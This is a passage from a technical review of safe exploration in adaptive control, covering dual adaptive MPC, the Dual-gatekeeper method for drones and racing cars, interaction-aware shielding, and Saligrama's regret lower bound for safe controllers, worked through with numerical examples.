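The experiments with learned models show less damage. CERL used neither optimism nor a reward for exploring, yet it nearly matched LAMBDA on its three navigation tasks, probably because a robot learns how it moves wherever it drives, and most of this knowledge also applies near obstacles. But CERL's creators note that enlarging the set of policies known to be safe generally requires some pure exploration, which their method does not provide. In the pendulum task, Vignola and colleagues found that their exploration requirement made little difference in the first episode,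 because the policy that only sought reward was already informative. Over the whole task, their method learnt faster than one that spent its first three or five episodes only exploring.

An agent can detect dense traffic and aggressive drivers from the movements of other cars, however cautiously it drives, so the forecasting experiments do not test the objection. A higher reward with adaptive limits on a busy motorway is not evidence that the same limits would work on a road with unknown grip.

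Of the contexts in these experiments, the wider car in Zhang and colleagues' tests is probably the closest to unknown grip. The agent observes its position, speed and steering angle, so it may not detect the extra width until a wheel leaves the road. CARL had fewer such failures than bolder methods and earned more reward, so caution helped even though the width was hard to learn safely. These results don't measure how much reward CARL lost by never learning the width, which would require a comparison with a controller that knew it from the start.

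## Deliberate probing inside verified limits

A robust adaptive controller that learns only from ordinary operation can miss chances to learn safely with little loss of performance. Usually many inputs are safe in every context of the uncertainty set, and some are much more informative than others. The controller can choose the more informative ones without loosening any limit. But the worst-case limits only determine which tests are allowed, so the controller also needs a way to value the information each test would provide.

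### Counting the benefit of a smaller uncertainty set

Suppose a tank has a newly installed second pump, and the level is 2 above its target. The old pump lowers the level by 0.5 per step. Each unit of input to the new pump lowers the level by an unknown amount between 0 and 1 and adds a penalty of 0.1. Disturbances never exceed 0.1. The controller minimises the sum of the deviations from the target after each step plus the penalties for using the new pump.

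A passive robust controller leaves the new pump off, because in the worst case running it costs money and moves nothing. With the old pump alone, ignoring disturbances, the deviations are 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, which sum to 3. Since the new pump never runs, the data never rule out a gain of zero.

The dual adaptive MPC of Parsi and colleagues would switch the pump on. It uses its best estimate of the gain, say 0.5, to predict the measurement that each input would produce. If the new pump runs at 2, the predicted measurement would leave only gains between 0.45 and 0.55. The controller then computes the worst-case cost over these gains. With a gain of at least 0.45, the new pump removes at least 0.9 in the first step, so the level falls to 0.6 above the target, and the two pumps remove the rest in the next step. The planned cost is about 0.8 instead of 3.

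Safety does not depend on the estimate. Every plan has a robust tube, which covers all gains from 0 to 1 and must stay inside the limits. It also has a predicted tube, which covers only the predicted set and affects only the cost. In the example, the strongest possible pump would lower the level to 0.6 below its target, far from the lower limit of 3. If the true gain is 0.1, the controller has overestimated the benefit of the test, but the tank doesn't run dry.

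The proof that a safe plan always exists still holds with the predicted tube. The predicted set is a subset of the current one, so any plan that fits the robust tube also meets the conditions for the predicted tube.

Parsi and colleagues simulated a system with two states, two inputs and two unknown parameters. The passive controller made little use of the second input, whose effect was very uncertain, and had a total cost of 6.04. A controller that used the predicted tube for the first two steps of each plan had a cost of 4.49. Using it for five steps lowered the cost to 4.21, 30% below the passive controller's.

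After ten steps, the uncertainty sets of the passive controller and the two-step version were about the same size. The two-step version had a narrower range for the parameter that affected the cost more, so a controller that measured only the size of the set would have missed the difference. These results come from a single simulated system, however, and probing increased the average solving time from 0.042 seconds per step to 0.89 seconds for the two-step version and 1 second for the five-step version. The problem is also non-convex because the edges of the predicted set depend on the input being optimised, so the optimiser can settle on a plan that is only locally best.

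#### Probing when the knowledge will be useful

Information is worth less when little time remains to use it. Parsi, Iannelli and Smith (2022), in *An explicit dual control approach for constrained reference tracking*, included the remaining time in the objective. Their controller has to follow a known sequence of targets for a fixed number of steps. It plans only a few steps ahead, so it multiplies the worst-case cost at the end of the plan by

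$$\beta = \frac{1-\lambda^{n}}{1-\lambda},$$

where $n$ is the number of steps left after the plan ends and $\lambda$ is the fraction of a deviation that the feedback rule is sure to leave, at most, after each step. In their simulation $\lambda$ was 0.96. With 80 steps left, a deviation at the end of the plan counts 24 times, and with 10 steps left it counts about 8 times. A test that would reduce this deviation is therefore worth less towards the end of the task, and the designer does not have to turn the probing down by hand.

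This version also predicts how several future inputs will shrink the set. Predicting the effect of only the next input is not enough if an unknown parameter determines how the present state affects the next state. The controller has already measured the present state, so its next input cannot change what the next measurement reveals about that parameter. The input does change the next state, which can make later measurements more informative.

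Parsi and colleagues simulated a system that had to reach five targets in 100 steps. They drew 50 true systems at random and ran each with four disturbance sequences. The average cost was 172.1 for a passive controller, 81.5 for the dual controller and 75.5 for an oracle that knew the parameters. The dual controller therefore avoided 94% of the extra cost that the passive controller incurred by not knowing the parameters.

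This figure probably overstates the benefit of probing. The passive controller used terminal sets (the safe regions in which each plan must end) that Parsi and colleagues computed in advance and describe as conservative. The dual controller recomputed its terminal sets as it learnt, so part of the difference may come from the sets. The benefit also varied with the true system. For some parameter values the passive controller did about as well, because ordinary operation already provided enough data. For others both controllers had high costs, because reaching the targets would have required inputs beyond the limits.

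In one run, the target stayed at zero for about the first twenty steps, and the system was already close to it. The dual controllers still moved the system as soon as a new target came within their planning horizon. The passive controller did not test the system, tracked the new target poorly and did not make full use of the second input until step 34. A controller whose prediction covered only two future inputs used large test signals because it planned as if the experiment had to be short. Controllers that covered five or eight used smaller signals and had lower costs.

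### Information bonuses and their weights

Many dual controllers use a simpler objective. They add up the cost of the task and subtract a bonus for information, multiplied by a weight $\gamma$ that the designer sets by hand:

$$\min\ \int \ell(x,u)\,dt \;-\; \gamma\,\log\det(\mathcal G + \eta I).$$

Here $\ell$ is the running cost of the task, and $\mathcal G$ is the matrix from the excitation conditions, computed for the planned inputs. For a single gain, $\mathcal G$ is the sum of the squares of those inputs. The small number $\eta$ keeps the logarithm finite.

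In a tank with one pump, a gain of 1 and the level at its target, an input $u$ causes a squared deviation of $u^2$ and receives a bonus of $\gamma\log(u^2+\eta)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $u^2 = \gamma - \eta$, so when $\eta$ is small the best input has a size of about $\sqrt\gamma$, which is 0.32 for $\gamma = 0.1$, 0.63 for $\gamma = 0.4$ and 1.41 for $\gamma = 2$. This size does not depend on how precise the gain estimate already is, so the controller keeps testing the pump long after the tests have stopped being useful.

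Naveed and colleagues varied the weight for a simulated racing car with a friction coefficient between 0.45 and 1.05. A passive controller, which updated the friction interval from ordinary driving, gives a comparison without any bonus:

| Controller | Lap time | Mission cost | Time spent on informative driving | Reduction of the friction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 77.10 s | 349 | none | 99.45% |
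| Weight 0.1 | 80.40 s | 387 | 73.80 s | 99.65% |
| Weight 0.4 | 77.90 s | 359 | 71.00 s | 99.97% |
| Weight 2 | 81.55 s | 397 | 76.45 s | 99.99% |

Every weighted controller drove informatively for more than 90% of the lap, and every one was slower than the passive controller. The middle of the three weights worked best, but a designer could find it only by trying several on the same track. Naveed and colleagues also list a weight of zero, with a lap time of 244.85 seconds. That controller never updated its friction interval, so its result shows how much time is lost without learning rather than without probing.

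Parsi and colleagues' objective needs no such weight because it expresses the benefit of information in the same units as the task cost. The designer still has to choose how far ahead to predict the uncertainty set, which is mainly a trade-off between computing time and performance.

### A separate exploration phase

A controller can also avoid the weight by exploring first and doing the task afterwards. Naveed and colleagues place several methods in this group, including the sequential exploration–exploitation framework in *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (Lew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) and the method in *First, Learn What You Don't Know* (Davydov, Djeumou and colleagues, 2025) for driving at the limits of handling. These methods reduce the uncertainty in a dedicated phase, then compute a robust policy for the learnt model.

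This order is most useful when the task has no robust solution at first. In the tank example, the limit is 3, disturbances reach up to 0.3, and the gain is between 0.5 and 1.5. The operator wants to hold the level at 2.5, but the highest level that is safe to plan is 2.4, so a controller that must guarantee the limits cannot accept the task. Planning for 2.5 requires a margin of at most 0.5, which requires knowing that the gain lies between 0.6 and 1.4. If the true gain is 1, a single input of 1.5 from the midpoint always narrows the range of possible gains that far, whatever the disturbance. The input is safe because the level rises no higher than 2.55 even with a gain of 1.5. The controller can then end the exploration phase and start the task.

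The condition for ending exploration matters as much as the tests. In this example, exploration ends once a robust plan for the task exists, which avoids measuring the gain more precisely than the task requires. A rule based on a fixed level of uncertainty may end exploration too early or prolong it to measure parameters that do not affect the task.

A separate probing phase also takes time in which the system does no useful work. A ten-second phase that shortens the remaining task by 5% saves time overall only if that task would otherwise take more than 200 seconds. The phase has no benefit if the passive controller would have collected the same data in its first seconds of normal operation, as it almost did on the race track.

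### Probes that must pass a check

The remaining approach keeps the information bonus but checks each manoeuvre before executing it. *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) lets a planner propose informative manoeuvres freely, but a manoeuvre must pass separate safety and cost checks. The 2026 version, Dual-gatekeeper, adds a method for systems with no backup that is safe by construction.

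#### One planning cycle

Consider a drone that flies between obstacles towards a goal. Its drag coefficient is unknown but lies between 0 and 1. Air resistance decelerates the drone at a rate equal to this coefficient times the square of its speed.

In each cycle, the controller first computes a backup, a robust plan to reach the goal with a tube around the planned path. It then generates informative manoeuvres of several lengths, for example 2, 4 and 6 seconds. Each minimises the task cost minus a weighted information bonus and must end on the centre line of the backup. The optimiser ignores robust safety at this stage, so some manoeuvres will be unsafe.

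The safety check builds a tube around each manoeuvre. It rejects the manoeuvre if the tube touches an obstacle or if the corrections that keep the drone in the tube could exceed the input limits. It also rejects it if the end of the tube does not fit inside the backup's tube. The full width must fit, not just the centre line, because the real drone may be some distance from its planned position.

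Next, the controller predicts how much each manoeuvre would reduce the uncertainty. Suppose the drone flies at a constant speed $v$ and disturbances change its acceleration by at most 0.1 m/s². Two drag coefficients that differ by $\Delta$ produce accelerations that differ by $\Delta v^2$. Disturbances can account for a difference of up to 0.2 m/s², so the coefficients that remain possible lie within $0.2/v^2$ of the true one, in an interval at most $0.4/v^2$ wide. This bound is 0.1 at 2 m/s. At 0.5 m/s it is 1.6, which is wider than the original interval, so the controller predicts no benefit.

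This bound is valid only if the drone flies exactly as planned. Dual-gatekeeper can instead simulate the manoeuvre with many random parameters and disturbances, update the uncertainty set in each simulation and average the results. The simulations include deviations from the plan but take more computation.

The score of each manoeuvre is the predicted reduction multiplied by $e^{-\lambda T}$, where $T$ is its length and $\lambda$ is a discount rate, so early information counts for more. The controller also compares the cost of the manoeuvre with the cost of following the backup for the same time. Suppose the discount rate is 0.1 per second and 3 units of the exploration budget remain:

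| Manoeuvre | Passes safety check | Extra cost | Predicted reduction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | yes | 1 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 4 seconds | yes | 4 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| 6 seconds | no | 5 | 0.90 | 0.49 |

The 6-second manoeuvre has the highest score but is unsafe, and the 4-second one exceeds the budget. The controller therefore commits to the 2-second manoeuvre and reduces the budget to 2. If no manoeuvre had qualified, it would have followed the backup for one short interval without reducing the budget. If it also could not compute a new backup, it would have continued with the previous plan. After each committed segment, it updates the uncertainty set from the new data and repeats the process.

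#### What the theorem guarantees

Naveed and colleagues prove for the drone version that the state and inputs stay within their limits throughout the mission and that the total predicted extra cost of exploration never exceeds the budget. The proof assumes, as robust adaptive MPC does, a correct noise bound and a constant context inside the initial set. It also assumes that the controller measures the full state, and it requires a feasible backup, with the drone inside its tube, at every replanning time. The previous backup normally meets this last condition.

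The budget limits only the predicted cost. The real extra cost depends on the true drag and the disturbances, and Naveed and colleagues note that limiting it would require further assumptions.

The 2025 version instead capped the total cost of the mission. Before each manoeuvre, the controller checked that the cost so far, the cost of following the backup to the end and the extra cost of the manoeuvre summed to less than the cap. For example, suppose that the backup would cost 100, the cap is 110 and a manoeuvre adds 5. If the drone then learns that its drag is low and the predicted total falls to 80, further exploration may add up to 30. Under the 2026 rule, a fall in the predicted cost does not add to the remaining budget. The proof for the total cap also assumes that a smaller uncertainty set never raises the cost of the backup.

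Neither version checks whether a manoeuvre will help the task enough to justify the resources it uses. The controller ranks manoeuvres by how much they reduce uncertainty, and a manoeuvre may pass every check even if the parameter hardly affects the task. The budget only limits how much such manoeuvres can waste. Naveed and colleagues leave the link between uncertainty and future mission cost to future work. The method of Parsi and colleagues calculates that link in every plan, but only for linear systems.

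#### Drone experiments

In the 2025 simulations, a drone with one unknown drag coefficient flew a single 6-second informative manoeuvre. Its interval for the coefficient shrank by 88%, and the mission's cost was 82.5% of the baseline, which was the cost of following the conservative backup without learning. A drone with two unknown drag coefficients had to fly through a narrow corridor, where the safety check rejected many manoeuvres. The interval for one coefficient shrank by 88.8%, but the other shrank by only 34%. The mission's cost was 81.3% of the baseline. In both cases, the cost was capped at 110% of the baseline.

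These results do not separate the benefit of probing from the benefit of learning, because the baseline did not learn at all. The 2026 simulations added a passive controller and one with a weighted information bonus. In three obstacle layouts, the costs relative to a controller without learning were:

| Layout | Passive | Weighted bonus | Dual-gatekeeper | Exploration budget used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
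| 1 | 70.85% | 91.26% | 64.13% | 0 of 16.88 |
| 2 | 78.20% | 81.52% | 77.72% | 0.81 of 12.98 |
| 3 | 78.24% | 80.84% | 77.19% | 0.08 of 13.87 |

Most of the cost reduction came from passive learning. Probing reduced the cost by another 7 percentage points in the first layout but by only about half a point and one point in the other two. Every learning method shrank the drag interval by more than 98%. The weighted controller shrank it most in every layout but had the highest cost of the three.

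Dual-gatekeeper used almost none of its budget, and none in the first layout. Its informative manoeuvres performed only slightly worse than the backup, probably because flying fast reveals the drag and also brings the drone to its goal sooner. Because probing and performance conflict little in these missions, the results give little evidence of how well the budget would limit a test that greatly reduced performance.

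#### Racing with unknown friction

A racing car has no tube that keeps it safe by construction. Its backup briefly follows the planned racing line, then switches to a fallback policy that drives slowly along the centre of the track. This switch may fail if the car is going too fast, so Dual-gatekeeper simulates both the backup and the informative manoeuvre 1,000 times each and counts the failures. Each run uses random disturbances and a random friction coefficient from the current interval. Dual-gatekeeper accepts the policy only if an upper confidence bound on the failure probability is below a chosen tolerance.

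At a tolerance of 5%, Dual-gatekeeper completed the lap in 76.40 seconds at a cost of 342, compared with 77.10 seconds and 349 for the passive controller, a cost reduction of about 2%. It spent 10.5 seconds on informative driving and used 0.66 out of a budget of 8.

Friction was easy to learn in this simulation. The sideways force of each tyre equals the friction coefficient multiplied by a known function of the tyre's slip angle. At the same slip angle, a coefficient of 1.05 gives 2.3 times the force of 0.45, even in gentle bends, so the passive controller could measure the friction without approaching the limit of grip. Gentle braking on an unknown road provides no such data, so we can't tell from these results how well Dual-gatekeeper would do there.

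The simulation check also gives a weaker guarantee than the tube. It covers one planning cycle, and the risks of successive cycles add up. If a lap consisted of twenty segments, each with an independent 5% risk, the car would finish without a violation only 36% of the time. The simulation also checks the state only at the simulated time steps and assumes that friction is uniformly distributed over the interval.

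Naveed and colleagues do not report violations for the full laps, but they do for a separate test in which the true friction was 0.45, the lowest value in the initial range. After 0.3 seconds the range had narrowed to 0.45 to 0.58. A short informative manoeuvre then failed in 22 of 1,000 simulations, which put the upper bound on its risk at 4.1%. A risk tolerance of 5% allowed the manoeuvre, and the car exceeded its tyre-force limit. At a tolerance of 10%, the controller chose a longer manoeuvre with a bound of 9.4%, and the car exceeded the limit again. At 1%, it chose a policy that had not failed in any simulation, and no violation occurred during the eight-second test.

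The failures were probably concentrated among the simulations with the lowest friction. If so, a car with a friction of 0.45 faced a much higher risk than the 2.2% average. The tolerance therefore has the same weakness as a limit on the average number of slides, which allows high risk on the few roads with poor grip. The tube method would have rejected the manoeuvre.

### Probing the behaviour of other people

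Sometimes the unknown part of the environment is a person. A driver who wants to merge into a busy lane does not know whether the next car will yield. Moving slightly towards the gap is a probe, since the other driver's reaction reveals something about their intentions.

Hu, Isele and colleagues (2024) address such situations with a shielding-aware dual control approach in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning*. A shield is a safety filter that monitors the system and overrides the planned input when the system is close to violating a safety constraint. A planner that does not account for these overrides will misjudge how much its probes will reduce performance.

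For example, suppose that waiting for a larger gap causes a 4-second delay and that the other driver yields with probability 0.8. Moving into the gap causes no delay if the other driver yields. If not, the planner assumes that the car can back off with a 1-second delay, so it estimates an average delay of 0.2 seconds and moves. But if the other driver doesn't yield, the cars come too close and the shield brakes hard, which is as bad as a 30-second delay. Moving is therefore equivalent to an average delay of 6 seconds, so waiting is better. A planner that accounts for the shield might also find a smaller movement that shows the car's intention without triggering the brakes.

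Dual-gatekeeper verifies that a whole manoeuvre is safe for the full uncertainty set before it starts, whereas a shield allows the manoeuvre to start and can interrupt it. A shield therefore permits bolder probes, but it requires an emergency action that still works at the moment of the interruption. Whether one exists depends on assumptions about the other driver, such as how hard they might accelerate.

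It is also hard to defend the assumption of a constant parameter when the system includes people. A drone's drag does not respond to the test, but a driver may yield or speed up because the other car moved towards the gap. Even if one test rules out an aggressive driver, that driver may become aggressive later, so the planner needs a model of how the person's behaviour can change.

### Computation, prior knowledge and changes during a probe

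The designs with worst-case guarantees all need a known form of the dynamics, a bound on the disturbances and an initial set that contains the true context. Beyond that, their requirements differ:

| Design | Main computation | Further knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dual adaptive MPC | One non-convex problem per step, about 1 second for two states | Linear dynamics, and a feedback rule that is stable for every context in the initial set |
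| Separate exploration phase | Tests first, then a robust plan for the task | A rule for ending the phase |
| Dual-gatekeeper with tubes | One backup and several manoeuvres per cycle | A backup that reaches the goal safely in every context, and an exploration budget |
| Dual-gatekeeper with simulations | Up to 64,000 verification runs per cycle | A simulator, a probability distribution over contexts and a safe fallback policy |

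For the drone, computing the backup took between 0.1 and 1 second, and computing each manoeuvre took a few hundred milliseconds. This is fast enough because the controller commits to a segment of two seconds or more at a time. Dual adaptive MPC solves its problem again at every step, so it suits slow processes better than fast vehicles. In 2022, Parsi and colleagues reformulated the problem so that the number of non-convex constraints no longer rises with the number of corners of the tube's cross-section.

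All of these designs assume that the context stays constant, and a change is more dangerous during a probe than during ordinary operation. In the earlier example, the gain of the tank's pump jumped to 1.5 after the controller had narrowed its estimate to between 0.83 and 1.17. The level can then leave the tube by up to 0.33 times the input, which is 0.12 for an ordinary correction of 0.36 and 0.6 for a probe of 1.8.

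However, the probe also makes the change easier to detect. If the disturbance happens to be zero, the test of 1.8 raises the level by 2.7, which is possible only if the gain is between 1.33 and 1.67. No gain in the current set fits this measurement, so the set becomes empty and the controller can raise an alarm. The ordinary correction changes the level by 0.54, which would fit any gain between 0.67 and 2.33, so the set does not change and the controller keeps relying on limits that no longer hold.

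How soon a method detects a change depends on its design. Dual adaptive MPC updates the set after every input. Dual-gatekeeper updates it only when a committed segment ends, so if the dynamics changed at the start of a 6-second manoeuvre, the drone would fly the rest of the manoeuvre relying on a tube that may no longer contain it. A method with a separate exploration phase may have stopped testing by the time the change occurs, and must then detect the change from ordinary data before it can return to exploring.

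The drone's backup doesn't solve the problem either, because the controller computes it for the current, reduced set. As in robust adaptive MPC, the drone would need a fallback that is safe for the whole initial set. The racing car's centre-line policy could be such a fallback if it is safe at a friction of 0.45. After an alarm, the controller would switch to the fallback, restore the initial set and start learning again.

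## When safe actions cannot reveal enough

A controller that probes within verified limits can use only tests that are safe in every plausible context. In some systems, no combination of such tests distinguishes the contexts well enough to justify acting on the difference. Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, derives a lower bound on the reward that any safe controller loses in these systems, including one that plans optimally over its beliefs.

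The work is a single-author preprint from July 2026, and its examples are mathematical models rather than experiments on machines. Its central inequality follows in a few lines from standard results on statistical tests, so researchers can check it easily. It is harder to judge how many real systems resemble the examples.

### Commitment and the evidence before it

Suppose the car on the unknown road is again travelling at 20 metres per second, so that it needs about 25 metres to stop on asphalt and 67 on snow. If it is still travelling at that speed 60 metres from a stationary queue, it can no longer stop in time on snow, so it is safe only if the road is asphalt. Braking would reveal the surface, but too late to help if it is snow.

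Saligrama calls this step commitment: the first action after which no safe continuation remains in a context that is still plausible. Robust adaptive MPC never commits against a context in its uncertainty set, because it always keeps a plan that is safe for the whole set. A controller with a limit on the probability of a violation may commit, but it needs strong evidence first, for the following reasons:

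1. The controller does not know the context, so its policy has to meet the safety limit in every plausible one. If commitment leads to a violation on snow, the policy may commit on snow only with a tiny probability, such as one in a million.
2. The controller chooses the committing action before it sees the result of that action. Its choice can therefore depend only on earlier observations.
3. If the earlier observations are about equally likely on snow and on asphalt, the policy commits about equally often on both.
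4. A policy that almost never commits on snow then almost never commits on asphalt either, and it loses the reward that only commitment makes possible.

Saligrama measures the evidence with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely the data are in the true context $\theta$ than in an alternative $\theta'$:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\ln\frac{P_{\theta}(\text{data})}{P_{\theta'}(\text{data})}\right].$$

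With natural logarithms, evidence is measured in nats. Data that provide 1 nat of evidence are typically about 2.7 times as likely in the true context as in the alternative, and data that provide 13.8 nats are about a million times as likely. The precommitment information $I$ is the largest divergence that any policy safe in both contexts can reach, counting only observations made before the committing action. Later observations may provide far more evidence, but the controller cannot use them to justify a decision it has already made.

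### A device with limited thermal headroom

Saligrama's simplest example is a device that heats up as it works. Its thermal headroom $d$ is the amount of heat it can still absorb before it overheats. In each round the controller chooses a command $u$, earns a reward equal to $u$, and uses up headroom:

$$d(t+1) = d(t) - \theta\,u(t)^2, \qquad d(t)\ge 0 .$$

The controller then receives a reading of $\theta u$ plus noise.

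In an example with 1,000 rounds, commands lie between 0 and 1, the initial headroom is 2 and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1. The device is either healthy, with $\theta = 0$, or worn, with $\theta = 1$. A healthy device never heats up, so the oracle runs it at full power and earns 1,000. On a worn device, the squares of all the commands may add up to at most 2. Spreading this allowance evenly gives a command of about 0.045 in every round and a total reward of 44.7. A controller that always allows for wear earns the same 44.7 on a healthy device, 955 less than the oracle.

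The controller commits with the first command that takes the sum of squared commands above 2. Each command $u$ provides $u^2/2$ nats of evidence, so the controller can collect at most 1 nat before it commits. This limit is the same for two full commands as for a thousand small ones. Waiting doesn't help, because a command of zero produces a reading of pure noise. The certified probes of the previous section have the same limit, since they must also stay within the headroom of a worn device.

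Suppose the safety limit allows a one-in-a-million chance of overheating over the whole run, and the controller uses up a worn device's headroom with two full commands. The two readings add up to 0 on average if the device is healthy and 2 if it is worn, with a standard deviation of 1.41 either way. To mistake a worn device for a healthy one at most once in a million times, the controller can commit to full power only if the sum is below −4.7. A healthy device has a sum that low about four times in 10,000, so the controller almost never runs a healthy device at full power.

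A longer run requires more evidence before commitment, but the device still provides at most 1 nat. Saligrama sets the permitted risk at $1/T^2$ for a run of $T$ rounds, so the required evidence grows as $2\ln T$ and reaches 27.6 nats for a million rounds.

### A lower bound on regret

For other systems, a direct calculation of the best test may be impossible. Saligrama's bound needs only three main quantities:

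$$R \ \ge\ G\left(\tfrac12 e^{-I}-\alpha\right)-\zeta .$$

Here $R$ is the regret in the true context, $\alpha$ is the highest probability of committing that the safety limit permits in the alternative context, $G$ is the reward that a policy gives up by not committing, and $I$ is the precommitment information. The small correction $\zeta$ accounts for the rare runs in which the policy violates its limits.

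The term $\tfrac12 e^{-I}$ comes from the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, a general limit on statistical tests. If the data carry at most $I$ nats, the probability of failing to commit in the true context and the probability of committing in the alternative sum to at least $\tfrac12 e^{-I}$. Subtracting $\alpha$ leaves a minimum probability of failing to commit in the true context. Multiplying by $G$ converts this probability into lost reward.

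For the thermal device, $G$ is 955, $I$ is 1 nat and $\alpha$ is one in a million. The factor in brackets is 0.184, so any policy that is safe for both devices falls short of the healthy oracle's 1,000 by at least about 176. The bound stays positive until $I$ reaches $\ln(1/(2\alpha))$, or about 13.1 nats.

Saligrama also proves a sharper version, which requires solving an equation numerically. In this example, it limits the probability of committing on a healthy device to about 9.5%, so the loss is at least 864. The direct calculation with two readings gives a loss close to the full 955. The general bounds are lower because they must hold for any system with 1 nat of information, regardless of the form of its noise.

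The result depends heavily on how strict the safety limit is. If the operator accepted a 5% chance of overheating a worn device, the controller could commit whenever the sum of the two readings was below −0.33, and it would do so on about 41% of healthy devices. The obstacle is therefore little evidence combined with a very low tolerance for error.

The size of the loss also depends on what the oracle could have gained. Suppose the better device is slightly worn, with $\theta = 0.25$, instead of perfectly healthy. Its headroom allows squared commands to add up to 8, which earns 89.4 over 1,000 rounds. The controller can collect at most 0.56 nats before commitment, and the bound guarantees a loss of about 12.7 out of the 44.7 gap between the two devices' earnings. This gap grows only as the square root of $T$, so the average loss per round falls towards zero even though the controller never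 closes the gap. In the healthy case, both the gap and the regret grow in proportion to $T$.

If the wear can take any value from 0 to 1, a small amount of wear is the more troublesome alternative. With $\theta = 0.09$, a device would still overheat at full power after about 22 rounds, but the controller could gather only 0.09 nats before exceeding that device's allowance. Comparing the healthy device with this one raises the simple bound from 176 to about 389.

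### Regulation with an unknown constraint

The same argument applies to a more conventional control problem, in which the controller has to hold a state $x$ near zero against a constant push $w$:

$$x(t+1)=\rho\,x(t)+w-p(t).$$

The controller has two inputs, $p$ and $q$, each between 0 and $U$. One of them draws down a hidden safety margin, and the controller does not know which. A sensor measures the amount drawn in each step, plus noise. The cost of a step is the square of the next state plus $\lambda(p^2+q^2)$.

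Suppose that only $q$ reduces the margin. The oracle then sets $p = w$ in every step and holds the state near zero. A controller that doesn't know this must allow for the possibility that $p$ reduces the margin, so the sum of all its $p$ inputs must stay below the initial margin. Testing $q$ doesn't solve this problem, because $q$ does reduce the margin.

For example, let $\rho = 0.5$, $w = U = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, with an initial margin of 1 and a noise variance of 1. Without control, the state settles at 2 and the cost is 4 per step, while the oracle's cost is about 0.1 per step. The precommitment information is at most about 1 nat. Saligrama's bound then gives a long-run loss of at least $\tfrac12 \times 3.9 \times e^{-1}$, or about 0.72 per step, which is about seven times the oracle's cost.

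The controller observes the state exactly, but this does not help because $p$ moves the state the same way in both contexts. Regret still grows in proportion to the number of steps in a second version where inputs can have either sign. In that version, the margin falls by the square of the draw, so reversing an input uses up more margin instead of restoring it.

Even a very weak effect on the margin can be an obstacle. Suppose that $q$ always draws on the margin and that $p$ might draw on it at a thousandth of that rate. Over a million steps, holding the state at zero would use a thousand times the available margin, but the controller could collect at most 0.0005 nats of evidence about this effect before commitment. Saligrama shows that as runs become longer, ever weaker effects of this kind are enough to block almost the whole benefit of control.

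### Partial knowledge of where a fault is

Limited evidence can still be useful when there are more than two contexts, because it may let the controller rule some out. In another of Saligrama's examples, one of a system's eight components drifts steadily towards its limit. The controller can run at full output for a fixed number of rounds before the faulty component reaches its limit, and it can inspect one component in each round. Readings average 2.5 for a faulty component and 0 for a healthy one, with a noise variance of 1.

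At the end of this period, the controller must choose which components to protect. Mitigation and output are both divided by the number of components it protects, so protecting all eight reduces output to an eighth. If it leaves out the faulty component, that component crosses its limit in the next round.

The controller removes a component from the list only when its readings are a million times as likely from a healthy component as from a faulty one. This takes 13.8 nats of evidence, and each inspection of a healthy component provides 3.1 on average, so the controller needs four or five inspections per component. Its 36 rounds of inspection are just about enough to examine all eight components that often.

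Saligrama simulated this case 100,000 times, with 1,000 rounds in each run:

| Controller | Average reward per round |
|---|---|
| Protects all eight components | 0.157 |
| Protects the components it has not ruled out | 0.389 |
| Oracle, which protects only the faulty component | 1 |

The list had 3.6 components on average. It had a single component in only 10.6% of runs and two to seven in 88.9%. This partial knowledge recovered 27.6% of the reward gap between full caution and the oracle. The controller never removed the faulty component from the list in these runs, but the safety guarantee comes from a proof, not from this result.

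Much of the remaining loss comes from the strict safety limit. If the controller spread its 36 inspections evenly and protected only the component with the highest average reading, it would choose the wrong component in roughly one run in a thousand, far more often than the limit allows.

### Braking from a conservative speed

Learning sacrifices much less reward when the safe action is also informative. In Saligrama's example, a vehicle with a fixed but unknown braking strength repeatedly approaches a wall. In each episode, the controller chooses the vehicle's speed on entering the braking zone, earns a reward equal to that speed, and then brakes as hard as possible. The vehicle is safe if it stops before the wall.

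Suppose the braking zone is 50 metres long and the vehicle can decelerate at 8 metres per second squared, but the controller knows only that the figure is at least 4. A vehicle with deceleration $a$ can stop within the zone from speeds up to $\sqrt{2\times 50\times a}$, so the controller enters at 20 metres per second, while the oracle enters at 28.3. When the vehicle brakes fully from 20 metres per second, it stops after 25 metres, which lets the controller measure its deceleration. The vehicle starts the next episode from the same position, so the test uses up nothing that later tests need.

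After each stop, the controller recalculates a lower limit for the deceleration and sets its speed accordingly. If the measurement noise has variance 1, Saligrama's formula places the lower limit below the average of $n$ measurements by

$$b_n=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{2(n+1)\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n+1}}{\delta}\right)},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted probability that the limit is ever too high. With $\delta$ at one in a million, and if the average measurement happens to equal the true value of 8, the entry speeds are:

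| Stops completed | Lower limit for the deceleration (m/s²) | Entry speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 20.0 |
| 4 | 4.98 | 22.3 |
| 25 | 6.87 | 26.2 |
| 100 | 7.43 | 27.3 |
| Oracle | 8.00 | 28.3 |

The loss in each episode shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of earlier episodes. The regret, which is the total loss over $T$ episodes, grows as $\sqrt{T\log T}$, so the average loss per episode approaches zero. A controller that always entered at 20 metres per second would lose 8.3 in every episode.

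The controller needs the safety allowance $b_n$ to avoid collisions. Without it, a certainty-equivalent controller overestimates the deceleration half the time and then hits the wall. More data make the overestimates smaller but no less frequent. After 25 stops, a typical overestimate of 0.2 would place the stopping point about 1.3 metres beyond the wall. This controller has an 82% chance of at least one collision by the eleventh episode. In Saligrama's 20,000 simulated runs of 5,000 episodes each, the controller with the allowance had no collisions, and its median speed rose from the cautious level towards the oracle's.

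This result differs from the earlier example of braking on a road with unknown grip because the constraints differ. Hard braking is a dangerous test if the driver must not slide at all, but it is the safest action if the car only has to stop before a wall. In that case, the dangerous choice is a high entry speed.

Saligrama's general theorem for such cases requires that the unknown number stay fixed, that lower values be known to be more cautious, and that the system return safely to the same starting state after each test. A car on an open road does not return to the same state after each test.

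### Excitation from noise and from the constraint itself

Other researchers have found slow growth of regret in constrained linear-quadratic control, where the dynamics are linear and the cost is a quadratic function of state and input. The controller doesn't know the matrices $A$ and $B$ in

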